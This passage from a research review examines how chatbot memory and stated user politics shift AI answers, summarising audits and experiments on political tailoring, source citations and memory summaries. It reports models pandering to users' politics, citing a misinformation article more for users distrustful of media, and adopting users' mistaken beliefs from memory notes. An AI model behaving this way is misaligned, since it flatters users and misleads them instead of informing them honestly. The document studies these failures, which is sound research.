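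Comparing memory on with memory off shows only what memory adds, so studies of beliefs also benefit from a group that doesn't use AI. That group lets researchers test whether a chatbot, with or without memory, leaves opposed users further apart than no chatbot would.

### What to measure

AI judges can score the slant of thousands of answers cheaply, and they agree with people reasonably well. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), the scores from a panel of AI judges correlated at 0.85 with the human consensus on 200 texts. Pairs of human raters agreed about as well (0.77) as pairs of AI judges (0.79). But the panel and the humans put about a fifth of the texts on different sides of neutral.

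Judges can agree with each other and still share a bias. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), three judges gave a text written to be balanced an average score of 15.5, compared with 50 for a clearly left-leaning text and −62 for a clearly right-leaning one. A score of zero therefore doesn't reliably mean "neutral". Comparing memory on with memory off cancels out this bias if it is the same in both conditions, as Fu and colleagues assume. It might differ if personalised answers contain phrases that a judge associates with a party, such as "as a small-business owner". Hiding the condition from the judge doesn't help if these phrases reveal it, so researchers should remove them or have people score answers from both conditions.

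Changes in slant are also harder to score than overall slant. Fu and colleagues used three judges, whose rankings of ordinary answers correlated at 0.91 or higher. The judges agreed less about how far answers moved when the model was given a user's identity and opinion, with agreement between pairs ranging from 0.38 to 0.76. Overall slant is easy to rank because it differs widely between topics. A change is measured by subtracting one score from another, which removes those differences but keeps the errors in both scores.

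These errors can reverse a study's conclusion. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science. Even with the best models they tested, AI labels led to the wrong conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses, most often by missing a real effect. The risk approached 70% for results near the threshold of statistical significance, where a small effect of memory could easily fall. Today's models are stronger, but that may not reduce the risk much, because labelling accuracy explained little of it. Using only 100 human labels gave better protection against false findings, but so few would often miss a small shift. Choosing the judges and their instructions before seeing any results at least prevents researchers from picking the version that gives the answer they want.

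Average slant can also mislead if memory affects whether the chatbot answers at all. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, counted refusals as an outcome and found that Claude answered 35% of questions about abortion from strongly conservative users and almost none from other users. Averaging only the answers would have hidden that difference.

Other outcomes answer different questions:

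- **Users' ratings** measure satisfaction. They are a poor test of balance, since users may like an answer because it leans their way. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) reports that ratings reflected users' expectations more than the model's performance, so merely telling people that memory is on might raise them.
- **Cited sources** are easy to count, but an answer can change its emphasis while citing the same articles.
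- **Forecasts** put the AI's estimate and the user's belief on the same scale, and events later show who was right. But Ana can expect the president's approval rating to fall and still approve of him.
- **Policy attitudes** are closer to what most people mean by political beliefs. They have no correct answer, and one conversation may be too short to move them.
- **Feelings towards the other party** can change when policy views don't. Ben might still oppose the tariffs but think better of the people who support them.

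### Why a developer interface may not match the consumer product

In many experiments, researchers' software sends text directly to a model through an application programming interface (API). The consumer product adds its own instructions, filters and tools. Wang, Baumann and colleagues asked seven systems the same questions through both the API and the consumer product, and accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API.

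The gap was much larger in a sycophancy test that presents the same personal conflict from opposite sides. Even with memory disabled, Claude Haiku 4.5 took the user's side both times 28 points more often in the consumer product than through the API. Adding publicly circulated versions of the products' hidden instructions to API requests barely reduced the gap in test scores. The researchers couldn't confirm that the products and the API used exactly the same model, so model differences may explain some of the gap.

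No simple correction can convert API results into chat interface results. In conversations about delusions and conspiracy theories, Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o behaved worse through the API, while GPT-5 behaved worse in the chat interface. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), which compared ChatGPT's product recommendations through the API and the chat interface, 61% of matched pairs had no source website in common.

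An API experiment can show what a model does with a particular memory, but the researcher chooses what is remembered, when it is used and how it is summarised. In the product, software makes those choices automatically. Comparing memory on with memory off would cancel out a constant gap between the API and the product, but not this difference. Researchers therefore have to test the product to find out how often memory changes users' answers in that way, and repeat the test when the product changes.

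| Design | Strengths | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| One written sentence, sent through an API | Isolates a single fact; allows placebos, fixed search results and many repetitions | Skips the product's own choice of what to store and retrieve; may make politics unusually prominent |
| Extracted profile or summary | Resembles how products condense conversations | Depends on what the summary keeps; may differ from the product's own summary |
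| Full conversation history | Preserves unstated hints and context | Hard to trace an effect to one remark; a borrowed history may not fit the person asking |
| Memories planted in new accounts | Uses the real product with a known history | The product decides what to save; new accounts lack years of ordinary use |
| Memory switch in users' own accounts | Uses real memories in the real product; the same user supplies both conditions | The amount of memory varies; "off" leaves some personal data; says nothing about beliefs unless users are asked |
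| Survey of users who chose their own setting | Large samples and long periods of ordinary use | Can't separate the effect of memory from differences between the people who choose it |
| Trial that randomises memory and measures beliefs | Shows whether memory changes beliefs; a no-AI group shows what the chatbot itself does | Usually short and in a research chatbot; people who drop out can make the groups differ |

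## How memories written by researchers change political answers

When researchers give a language model a note about a user's politics, its answers usually move towards the user's side. How far they move varies a great deal between models and depends on whether the note names a party, states an opinion or only hints at one. In *Filter Bubbles and Affective Polarization in User-Personalized Large Language Model Outputs*, Lazovich (2023) told ChatGPT-3.5 a user's political affiliation before asking it about politicians and news organisations. The model tended to describe figures and outlets more positively to users who shared their left or right leaning.

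Later experiments cover many more models. Some measure the position a model takes and others the sources it cites.

### Asking models whether they agree

*Framing the Narrative* tested ten models with POLI-SHIFT, a set of questions on ten contested topics, including immigration, abortion and gun control, in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. The models first answered questions from each country's national election survey on a five-point scale, without any information about the user. They then answered the same questions after being given a short biography of the user. The biographies varied in political ideology, race, gender, age and education, and described 2,700 different users.

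Eight of the ten models completed the biography test, and all eight shifted their answers towards the user's stated ideology. The gap between the answers for liberal and conservative users ranged from 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B, or 15% to 37% of the scale's full range. After allowing for the other attributes, ideology explained between 10% and 37% of the variation in each model's answers. Race, gender, age and education each explained less than 2%, although all four are related to how people vote.

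A ninth model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, gave a usable rating for only 59% of the biography questions, even after retries. It failed more often when the user was conservative, much as Claude did in Timoneda's audit. The researchers left Flash-Lite out of the comparison.

The same researchers also varied the wording of the questions without supplying a biography. One version might mention "illegal immigrants" and the other "undocumented migrants". Across all ten models, opposing terms moved the answers 0.74 points apart, and questions built on opposing assumptions moved them 1.14 points apart. Changing the terms alone reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for the seven open-weight models (those anyone can download) and 4.2% for the three closed ones. A chatbot with no memory can therefore still adapt to a user's politics, because people reveal their politics in the way they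 ask, and any effect of memory is added to an adjustment the question may already have caused.

In *LLMs are ideological chameleons*, Soares, Almeida and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in Brazil. Instead of writing biographies, they used one sentence in Portuguese to tell the model that its user identified with the left or with the right. In a third condition, they left this sentence out. Each of 21 models rated its agreement with 112 statements, which formed 56 opposing pairs on subjects such as welfare, crime and the environment. The researchers combined the 47,376 ratings into a score from −4 (complete agreement with the left) to +4 (complete agreement with the right).

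All 21 models moved towards the user's political views. With no information about the user, 20 of them scored to the left of zero, but most crossed to the right when the user was right-wing. The shifts were largest on the economy and security, and smallest on corruption and democratic institutions. Larger models were not clearly more or less prone to shift.

A small shift in this test doesn't always mean that a model resists flattery. Llama 3.1 8B changed its answers least, according to *Artificial intelligence acts as an 'ideological chameleon' and may deepen political polarization* (La Banca, 2026), a report from the study's funder. But that model agreed with more than 90% of the statements whoever the user was. Since the statements came in opposing pairs, it must have agreed with both sides in at least four pairs out of five, so its answers had little room to change. La Banca also says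 the models omit facts that conflict with the user's view, but the study can't show this, because the models only chose one of five options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

Ana would probably ask a chatbot what tariffs have done to prices, not how strongly it agrees that tariffs are good. A model that changes its rating on a survey question might still tell her and Ben much the same thing about prices. Tests that have the model write a text are closer to ordinary use.

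### A user's identity and a user's opinion

Fu and colleagues had 13 models comment on 450 short news items, each of which contained evidence for both sides of a policy question. In one item, stricter air-quality rules led to a 22% rise in new renewable energy projects and a 12% rise in manufacturers' compliance costs. The model wrote up to 200 words about the item under one of four conditions:

- **Baseline:** the news item alone.
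- **Identity:** the item and a profile of the user as a member of one of nine groups in the Pew Research Center's typology of American voters, which runs from the Progressive Left to Faith and Flag Conservatives.
- **Opinion:** the item and a first-person paragraph in which the user argues for one side without revealing any identity.
- **Both:** the item, the profile and the paragraph.

Three AI judges scored each text from −10 (extreme left) to +10 (extreme right). Identity alone moved all 13 models' answers toward the user's group, even though the user had said nothing about the issue. The gap in scores between answers for right-leaning and left-leaning users ranged from 4.0 points for Mistral Small 3.2 to 15.8 for Kimi K2.5.

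Across the 13 models, those that responded most to a user's identity tended to respond least to the user's opinions (a rank correlation of −0.76). Llama 3.3 70B, one of the models least affected by identity, had a gap of 10.3 points between users who argued for the right and users who argued for the left. Qwen3-32B had a gap of only 1.1 points. Kimi K2.5 moved away from the user's opinion, with a gap of 5.2 points. A test that supplies only party labels would therefore be a poor guide to how a model treats a remembered opinion, such as Ana's remark about the tariffs.

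When a user supplied both, the combined shift was smaller than the sum of the two separate shifts. It averaged between 3.8 and 7.1 points, depending on the model, while the separate shifts added up to between 6.6 and 10.5. In most cases, the combined shift was close to the larger of the separate shifts. If memory works the same way, a stored note that Ana likes the tariffs would add little when her question already makes that clear, and would matter most when she asks a neutral question.

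Sometimes the two signals pointed in opposite directions. When a user from the group called Committed Conservatives argued for a left-leaning position, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B still moved to the right, by 6.9 and 6.8 points. A chatbot that stores a user's party could therefore treat the user as a typical member of that party and ignore what they have just said. The exact numbers are uncertain, because the judges' scores correlated only moderately (0.63) with human ratings of 100 answers written with both signals present.

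Knowing a user's identity also changed the answers, but with fewer visible signs of one-sidedness than knowing the user's opinion. The judges found that 18% of baseline texts treated one position as the only defensible one, compared with 30% of texts written for a user with a known identity and 38% of those for a user with a stated opinion. The shares that left out one side's facts were 9%, 20% and 28%, respectively.

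These shifts are probably larger than those a stored memory would cause, because the prompt told the model that it was writing for a user with a particular background and asked for an opinion.

### Politics the user never labels

*AI Pandering* (2026) audited ChatGPT and Grok, which had to infer the user's politics from the conversation. Other language models played the users, each adopting a political persona and discussing immigration, election integrity or vaccine safety over several turns without stating an ideology. The chatbots moved towards the user's initial viewpoint in 60% to 90% of conversations. They also recommended different news sources to different personas and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. The effect appeared early in a conversation and was strongest for extreme personas. In some cases, the chatbot went on to encourage action in line with the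 user's views.

The 60% to 90% figure is a share of conversations, so it doesn't measure how far a typical answer moved. A language model playing an extreme persona may also express its views more consistently than a real person would. Still, the audit is good evidence that models adapt even when they aren't given a party label.

In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu used ChatGPT's own memory feature to carry a user's views from one chat to the next. One persona held views typical of Republican voters on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination, a second held the opposite views, and a third, neutral persona expressed none. The researchers got ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, to save the partisan views as memories, and asked it eight questions in new chats. They repeated the questions with the same views entered as custom instructions.

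Some answers matched the personas. When asked for three ways to improve America, ChatGPT recommended better education to every persona, but the details differed. With the Republican memories, it suggested teaching national history and values to unite the country. With the Democratic ones, it suggested funding public schools and making college affordable. When asked for the world's three biggest problems, it listed climate change first for the Democratic and neutral personas, and environmental degradation third for the Republican one. Custom instructions could have a more obvious effect. When given the Republican views as custom instructions, ChatGPT proposed finishing the border barriers, although none of the four views concerned immigration.

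Other answers showed no political pattern. ChatGPT offered much the same scientific developments to every persona, and its choice of news stories had no clear relation to the persona's politics. When the researchers asked for news again on another day, it gave the same persona mostly different stories.

That variation is the main problem with the test. The researchers compared the answers by reading them, but they asked six of the eight questions only once in each setting, so they couldn't separate an effect of memory from random variation. Their measure of word overlap, the number of distinct words two answers share divided by the number that appear in either, suggests that this variation could be large. The two partisan personas' answers with memory had an average overlap of 0.24. The Republican persona's answers with memory and with custom instructions should resemble each other, but their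 overlap was only 0.23. Word overlap doesn't measure slant, so these figures don't refute the researchers' reading. Still, the study is better evidence that ChatGPT's memory can affect political answers than of how often or how much it does.

### The sources a model cites

Hagar ran his experiment in October 2026, using five questions about that year's midterm elections. They covered the consequences of the elections, how likely fraud was to help decide them, how voters could stay informed, recent stories about a Senate candidate, and which party would win the Senate. He tested three OpenAI models (GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Astra) and three Anthropic models (Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5.5).

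Each question came with ten search results. Three were from left-leaning publishers, three from centrist ones and three from right-leaning ones, according to AllSides, an organisation that rates the political leaning of news outlets. The tenth promoted a false claim or conspiracy theory, such as an unsupported allegation that noncitizens were voting in large numbers to steal elections. The model saw the title and a 40-word excerpt of each result, and could open the full text.

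There were ten memory conditions. One had no memory, and the other nine each gave the model a brief note without saying how to use it:

- the user identifies as a Republican, or as a Democrat (two conditions);
- the user works as a college professor, one of the most Democratic occupations in the United States, or as a real estate broker, one of the most Republican (two conditions);
- the user likes to read a particular left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning publisher from the search results (three conditions);
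- the user doesn't trust the mainstream media and is developing a theory about problems with the integrity of the election;
- the user keeps a houseplant on their desk, which served as a placebo.

Every model answered each question ten times under each condition, which gave 3,000 answers. For each answer, Hagar calculated a balance score from the first three articles cited. He subtracted the number of left-leaning articles from the number of right-leaning ones and divided by the number of articles, so −1 means all leaned left and +1 means all leaned right. The table gives the average changes across the six models, compared with no memory.

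| Memory | What changed | Average change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes a left-leaning publisher | Publisher among first three citations | +33 points | 29 to 38 |
| Likes a centrist publisher | Publisher among first three citations | +33 points | 28 to 37 |
| Likes a right-leaning publisher | Publisher among first three citations | +39 points | 34 to 44 |
| Republican | Balance score | +0.125 | 0.081 to 0.166 |
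| Democrat | Balance score | −0.035 | −0.072 to 0.002 |
| Distrusts the media | Balance score | +0.123 | 0.085 to 0.161 |
| Distrusts the media | Misinformation article cited anywhere | +6.3 points | 2.7 to 10.0 |
| College professor | Balance score | −0.04 | −0.074 to −0.001 |
| Real estate broker | Balance score | −0.03 | −0.07 to 0.01 |
| Houseplant | Balance score | +0.013 | −0.025 to 0.051 |

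A note that the user preferred a particular publisher had by far the largest effect. When the note named a right-leaning publisher, GPT-6 Luna put it among the first three citations in 58% of answers, compared with 8% without the note. The OpenAI models normally cited about three of the ten articles, so the note often added a source they would otherwise have left out. The Claude models cited about seven, and mostly moved the preferred publisher nearer the front. People who like a newspaper may be glad to see it first, so this looks more like ordinary service than flattery. But two people who prefer different publishers would then start with different articles on the same election.

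The Republican note moved the balance score as much as if one left-leaning article had been replaced with a right-leaning one in about one in five answers. All six models moved to the right, but when Hagar tested each model separately, the change was statistically clear only for GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Without a memory, all six leaned left, with scores from −0.10 to −0.36. GPT-6.1 Sol started at −0.36 and moved by 0.24, so its citations for a Republican still leaned slightly left, at about −0.12. The note tilted its sources towards the user, which also brought them closer to an even split between left and right.

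The increase in misinformation came from the Claude models, mainly Opus 5.5. With the note about media distrust, Opus 5.5 cited the misinformation article in 54% of its answers, up from 24%. Fable 5.1 rose from 6% to 20%, though this increase could be due to chance after correction for testing several models, and Sonnet 5.5 fell from 26% to 20%. The OpenAI models never cited these articles under either condition. The extra citations nearly always came after the first three citations in an answer. Hagar's count included citations that criticised an article, so Opus 5.5 may sometimes have been correcting a claim the user was likely to have seen. Because the note combined distrust of the media with a theory about the election, we can't tell which of the two led to the extra citations.

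Neither occupation had a significant effect, and the broker note moved the score slightly to the left, the opposite of the stereotype. The houseplant note had no detectable effect on average, but it seemed to affect some models. It moved Opus 5.5 to the right by 0.133, more than the Republican note did (0.073). Hagar checked five outcomes in six models, so one or two odd results like this are unsurprising, but they are a reason to trust the averages more than any single model's figures.

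Hagar didn't score the text of the answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether their slant changed too.

### Why answers moved further for Republicans

Hagar's Republican note shifted answers more than the Democrat note did, but the contrast is weaker than statistical significance alone suggests. Compared with no memory, only the Republican shift was statistically significant, and it was about 3.6 times as large as the Democrat one. Compared with the houseplant note, the shifts were +0.110 for the Republican note and −0.052 for the Democrat note, a ratio of about two, and the Democrat shift was statistically distinguishable from zero.

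Hagar suggests that the models' citations already leaned left, so they had less room to move further left. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested this idea with a much larger asymmetry. They gave six models multiple-choice questions from opinion surveys, sometimes preceded by a sentence such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." For the 500 questions that most divided the parties, they checked whether each answer was closer to Democrats' or Republicans' answers.

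Without the extra sentence, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70% to 77% of the questions. This rose to between 85% and 93% when the sentence described a progressive Democrat, and fell to between 14% and 43% when it described a conservative Republican. On a finer measure of the distance between a model's answers and each party's, the shift to the right was eight times as large as the shift to the left.

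Much of the difference disappears once we account for how many answers could move in each direction. Using the midpoint of each range, the progressive sentence moved about 58% of the answers that had been closer to Republicans, and the conservative sentence moved about 61% of those that had been closer to Democrats. The further left a model started, the further right it tended to move for a conservative (a correlation of 0.80). Törnberg and Schimmel take this as a sign that the models were adapting to the user, since a model with a firm left-wing leaning should move less. However, the correlation comes from only six models and is partly built into the measure, because if all the models end up in similar places, those that start further left have to move further.

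The models' leftward starting point may itself come from adapting to the user they assume they have. Törnberg and Schimmel asked models which answer the person asking wanted to hear. With no information about that person, the models chose the option Democrats favour 75% of the time, compared with 87% when told the person was a progressive Democrat and 19% when told the person was a conservative Republican. When asked who the person was likely to be, they described a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of cases, often because the question was multiple choice. If so, a model without memory is already answering for a guessed user whose views are closer to a Democrat's, and turning memory on changes its answers more for a Republican. The guess may be different outside these tests, because an ordinary question about tariffs doesn't look like a survey.

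The Brazilian results mostly fit the same pattern. Most models moved further for right-wing users, and Grok 4.1, the only model that started on the right, moved further for left-wing users. Gemini 2.5 Flash was an exception, since it started on the left but moved further left than right. Soares and colleagues offer another explanation for the general pattern. Language models wrote the statements, and the right-wing ones may have been harder to endorse. That could make the models look left-leaning at the start and exaggerate the shift needed to reach the other side.

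A leftward starting point remains the best-supported explanation of the party asymmetry, but one result points against it. When *Framing the Narrative* compared loaded questions with the plain survey questions, wording that favoured the broadly liberal side moved answers by 0.74 points, while wording that favoured the other side moved them by only 0.23. The two kinds of wording were tested on different questions, which may explain part of the gap.

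### Whether a party label can stand in for a memory

The single note "The user identifies as a Republican" could have a larger or smaller effect than a real memory would. People with memories in Dash and colleagues' data had about 32 entries each, few of which recorded political views. In POLI-SHIFT, ideology had a strong effect even when it was one of five facts about the user. This suggests the effect may persist alongside other notes, but five facts are far fewer than 32 entries.

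The label is also less specific than what ChatGPT saves. After a discussion of abortion, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu found a three-sentence memory that began "Strongly supports abortion rights", then gave the user's reasons and their wish for better education on the subject, without naming a party. This memory is closer to the opinion condition in the experiment by Fu and colleagues than to the identity condition. Their results show that using a label instead would greatly exaggerate the effect of a remembered opinion for Kimi K2.5 and understate it for Llama 3.3 70B.

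Models may also treat some labels as instructions. For example, a model could interpret "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as a request for a conservative view. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably explains part of their result but doubt that it explains all of it, because the models also predicted that a left-leaning answer would please a user who had given no instruction. Hagar's notes avoid most of this problem because they state a fact about the user and contain no request.

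Without a political label, facts about who the user is seem to have little effect on a chatbot's answers. Occupation had no clear effect on citations, and race, age and education had small effects on survey answers. The user's views can have a larger effect, even without a label. The chatbots in *AI Pandering* adapted to users who never named their ideology, and GPT-4o gave border security as a way to improve America after reading four opinions about other subjects. So a memory probably has to include something the user thinks, not just a fact that correlates with it, before it shifts an answer much.

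The objection is weakest against the largest effect in Hagar's experiment, which came from the memory "The user likes to read Fox News". That memory has the same form as "User likes Nirvana", an entry that ChatGPT did save. ChatGPT could save such a note after a user asked for a summary of an article or help with a subscription, even if the user never discussed politics.

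## How real users' histories change the answers they get

In most of the experiments so far, researchers told the model something about the user's politics. Real histories are mostly homework, recipes and emails, and may contain little about politics. Two studies have tested how such histories affect models' political answers. One collected two weeks of students' conversations and gave them to several models. The other tested ChatGPT in voters' own accounts just before the 2026 midterm elections.

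### Two weeks of students' conversations

The first of these studies, *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026), recruited 38 students at US colleges who already used chatbots on most days. Seventeen described themselves as liberal or very liberal, 10 as moderate, and 11 as conservative or very conservative. For about two weeks, they asked their usual questions on a study website that ran on OpenAI's GPT 4.1 Mini. They sent an average of 90 queries each, with a range of 14 to 277. The website kept each student's exchanges in one continuous conversation.

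These histories contained little politics. The most common topics included greetings, help with writing, looking after a home and personal finance. Topics closer to politics, such as geopolitics and political leadership, came from three students at most.

The researchers then asked two models, GPT 4.1 Mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, to explain one policy the US government could adopt on each of ten subjects, including abortion, immigration and trade. For each subject, a student saw two short answers from the same model, one written with the student's history and one without it. The student rated how closely each answer matched their political views, from 1 (very dissimilar) to 4 (very similar).

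Jain and colleagues used these ratings to measure perspective sycophancy, which means framing information from the user's viewpoint without openly endorsing that viewpoint. This could look like the two answers on election integrity in their sample survey question, one proposing that voters show photo ID and the other proposing paper ballots for all federal elections. Neither answer flatters the reader or openly takes a side, but a conservative and a liberal might well rate them differently.

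Adding the history did not, by itself, clearly bring answers closer to the students' views. The estimated change was +0.18 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and −0.04 for GPT 4.1 Mini, and neither differed clearly from zero. With 38 people, these estimates are rough. The 95% interval for Claude runs from about −0.28 to +0.64, so a fairly large effect is still possible. Students gave different ratings to the answers written with and without the history in 48% of pairs. But they rated only one answer of each kind, so we don't know how often they would have rated two answers written without the history differently.

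The result changed when the researchers accounted for how well each model could infer a student's politics. They had the models guess each student's politics from the history, and the students rated the guesses for accuracy. GPT 4.1 Mini's guess was at least somewhat accurate for 71% of students, and Claude Sonnet 4's for 45%. The more accurate the guess, the more closely the answers written with the history matched the student's views. Students whose views the model described very accurately rated this match about 0.4 points higher for Claude and 0.25 points higher for GPT 4.1 Mini than students whose views it didn't infer at all. The difference was half as large when the guess was "somewhat accurate".

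A model can presumably tailor an answer only to views it can detect, but the students' accuracy ratings are a loose measure of detection. In another sample question from the survey, the history covers statistics, lab results and professional emails. One guess is that the student is pragmatic, evidence-based and probably moderate, and the other is a refusal to infer anything. The first is general enough that many people would accept it as a description of themselves.

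The statistical model also doesn't adjust for how the well-understood students rated the answers written without their history. If those students liked all the answers more, the ratings would rise with the chatbot's understanding even if the history had changed nothing. The researchers also plotted the change within each pair of answers, which avoids this problem, and the change tended to be more positive where the chatbot understood the student better. So the pattern is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

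### Why a profile can do more than the whole history

Jain and colleagues found much larger effects in a separate test of personal advice. They took ten conflicts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and rewrote them as questions a student might ask. In one, the user refuses to watch *The Sound of Music* with a friend's family at Christmas. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o labelled the answers, and its labels matched those of the majority of three human annotators on about 82% of a sample of 300 answers.

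This test also used two other kinds of context. One was a set of ChatGPT-generated conversations, unrelated to the student and as long as the student's history. The other was a memory profile, in which a model summarised the student's history in up to 20 sentences. The table shows how often each model gave sycophantic advice without context, and by how many percentage points each kind of context changed that rate.

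| Model | No context | Unrelated conversations | Student's own history | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9 | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | −1 (n.s.) | +2 (n.s.) | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +5 | +4 | +16 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | −9 | +5 (n.s.) | +3 (n.s.) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15 | +25 | −6 (n.s.) |

(n.s. = not statistically significant)

Adding a profile raised the share of answers in which Gemini 2.5 Pro sided with the user from 30% to about 75%. GPT 5.1, the newest model tested, showed no significant change with either the history or the profile, although an analysis combining all the conditions found a small rise of 6 points with profiles.

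The unrelated conversations serve as a control for the effect of adding that much text of any kind. Gemini became almost as agreeable after reading these artificial chats as after reading the student's own, so most of the effect of a raw history on Gemini had nothing to do with the student. But unrelated text made GPT 5.1 less agreeable, so its advice was about 14 points more agreeable when it had the student's history than when it had unrelated text of the same length.

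The political test used only raw histories, so these results don't show how profiles affect political answers. They do raise the question of why a profile would have a larger effect than the history it came from, which contains more information. This question matters for ChatGPT, because it condenses information about its users.

Jain and colleagues point to the instructions as an explanation, because the prompt that came with the profile told the model to pick out the user's key personality traits and use them in its reply, while the raw history came with no such instruction. How well a model understood a student's personality, by the student's own rating, made no significant difference to how agreeable its advice was, which fits this explanation. But the profile also replaced the conversation with a short description, so the test changed two things at once.

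In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) started with 598 questions about science, medicine and everyday morality that have accepted answers. For each question, language models simulated a short conversation in which a user expressed a mistaken belief. The researchers then asked a model the question, along with either the whole conversation or the notes that a commercial memory system had extracted from it. They counted how often a model that had answered correctly without any context switched to the user's mistaken answer.

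On the moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time when it received the whole conversation and 41.2% of the time when it received notes from a system called Mem0. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 1.6% to 40.2%. Mem0 supplied only one or two notes each time on these questions, averaging 47 tokens (the word fragments that models process). The increase was much smaller on science and medicine questions, where GPT-5.2 went from 1.1% to between 2.6% and 3.7%, depending on the memory system.

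To find the cause, the researchers swapped the text and the surrounding prompt independently. On the moral questions, models switched to the user's mistaken answer at these rates:

| | Minimal prompt | Prompt that presents the text as memories |
|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation | 12.6% | 21.4% |
| Extracted notes | 27.7% | 31.2% |

Presenting a conversation as memories raised the rate by about 9 points, which supports the idea that instructions matter. Replacing the conversation with notes, under the same minimal prompt, raised it by 15 points. Most of the increase therefore came from what the notes left out.

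The assistant often corrected the user in these conversations, but memory systems such as Mem0 mainly record what the user said. When the researchers made the assistant openly critical of the mistaken belief instead of supportive, the rate with Mem0 barely changed, from 43.7% to 42.1%. With Zep, which records more of what the assistant says, it fell from 24.8% to 15.7%. When the user admitted the mistake during the conversation, the rate with Mem0 dropped to 6.9%, because the notes then recorded the change of mind.

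Suppose Ana says tariffs will bring back factory jobs, and the chatbot replies with evidence that earlier tariffs did not. A note that says "User believes tariffs will bring back factory jobs" is accurate but leaves out that evidence. Most of the ChatGPT memories that Dash and colleagues studied are accurate in the same way, but accuracy doesn't prevent the omission, because the note describes only Ana's belief and the evidence came from the chatbot.

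Short notes needn't have this effect. When Bensal and colleagues replaced Mem0's notes with a summary that covered both speakers, aiming for about the same compression, the rate on moral questions fell from 41.0% to 12.8%. The models also did slightly better on a separate test of factual recall. A warning that memories might contain misconceptions lowered the rate only to 26.5%. How a company writes its summaries could therefore matter more than whether it offers memory.

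Notes can also help when the user is right. In those conversations, they led models that had been wrong to adopt the right answer on at least 72% of moral questions. The notes make the model follow the user, whether the user is right or wrong.

Applying this to politics takes some guesswork, because the moral questions had answers that nearly everyone accepts, and the conversations were synthetic and built around a mistake. A contested political question has no such answer, which might make the model easier to sway, but companies may train their models to be careful with these questions. The experiments ran in March 2026, before OpenAI introduced the stronger version of dreaming. It is not yet known whether dreaming's synthesised profiles keep ChatGPT's side of a conversation.

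### ChatGPT in voters' own accounts

The Center for Information Technology Policy tested ChatGPT using people's existing accounts. Between October 31 and November 3, 2026, it recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. The participants first reported their party, ideology, feelings towards each party and voting intention. The researchers didn't pass these answers to ChatGPT, so it could infer a participant's politics only from what the account already held.

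The participants installed a browser extension that sent the same questions through their own accounts, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Political scientists had chosen the questions, which were of four kinds:

- candidates' positions, such as where Ohio's Senate candidates stand on corporate corruption;
- the current administration, such as how the tariffs have affected the country;
- voting advice, such as whom to support in the Texas Senate race if the cost of living matters most;
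- local election news, such as what happened at a Trump rally in Port Huron, Michigan.

Two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, scored each answer's slant from −3 (Democratic side) to +3 (Republican side). They were given all four answers to a question together, in random order and without labels showing which had used memory. Scoring answers side by side makes small differences easier to detect, but it may also spread out the scores of answers that would otherwise have been rated the same.

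Memory changed the slant of answers and, on average, moved them towards the user's own party. The Center reports both effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary, and says that 0.12 standard deviations is roughly 0.1 points on the judges' scale. The other figures in points below use that conversion, so they are also approximate.

| | Standard deviations | Points on the seven-point scale | Share of the scale's range |
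|---|---|---|---|
| On-off difference beyond random variation | 0.12 | about 0.1 | about 1.7% |
| Average shift towards the user's own party | 0.10 | about 0.08 | about 1.4% |
| Resulting gap between a Democrat's and a Republican's answers, if both shift equally | 0.20 | about 0.17 | about 2.8% |

The evidence that memory changes the slant of answers (p < 0.001) is stronger than the evidence that it shifts them towards the user's party (p < 0.05). If the second p-value was close to 0.05, the true shift could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 0.2 standard deviations.

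The first two rows also suggest that memory changes individual answers more than the average shift implies. Any two answers already differ by chance, so a small push in one direction widens some gaps and narrows others. If, for illustration, these random differences have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the same scale, a uniform push of 0.10 would increase the average gap by only about 0.01. To increase it by 0.12, memory would have to move each answer by about 0.4 in one direction or the other. Many of those changes would then cancel out, with some answers moving towards the user's party and others away from it. If the random differences were much smaller, 0.10 and 0.12 could describe nearly the same shift.

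Two examples from the audit show what larger changes look like. A Republican in Ohio who cared most about prescription drug costs asked whom to vote for. The judges scored the answer −1.5 with memory off and 0 with memory on. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer that scored 0 with memory off. With memory on, the answer scored −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate. These shifts are far from typical, at roughly 18 and 36 times the average.

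Outright recommendations like the one in Michigan were very rare. The judges found two among 576 voting-advice answers, both with memory on. That is too few to conclude that memory makes them more likely, since both would land in the memory-on condition a quarter of the time by chance.

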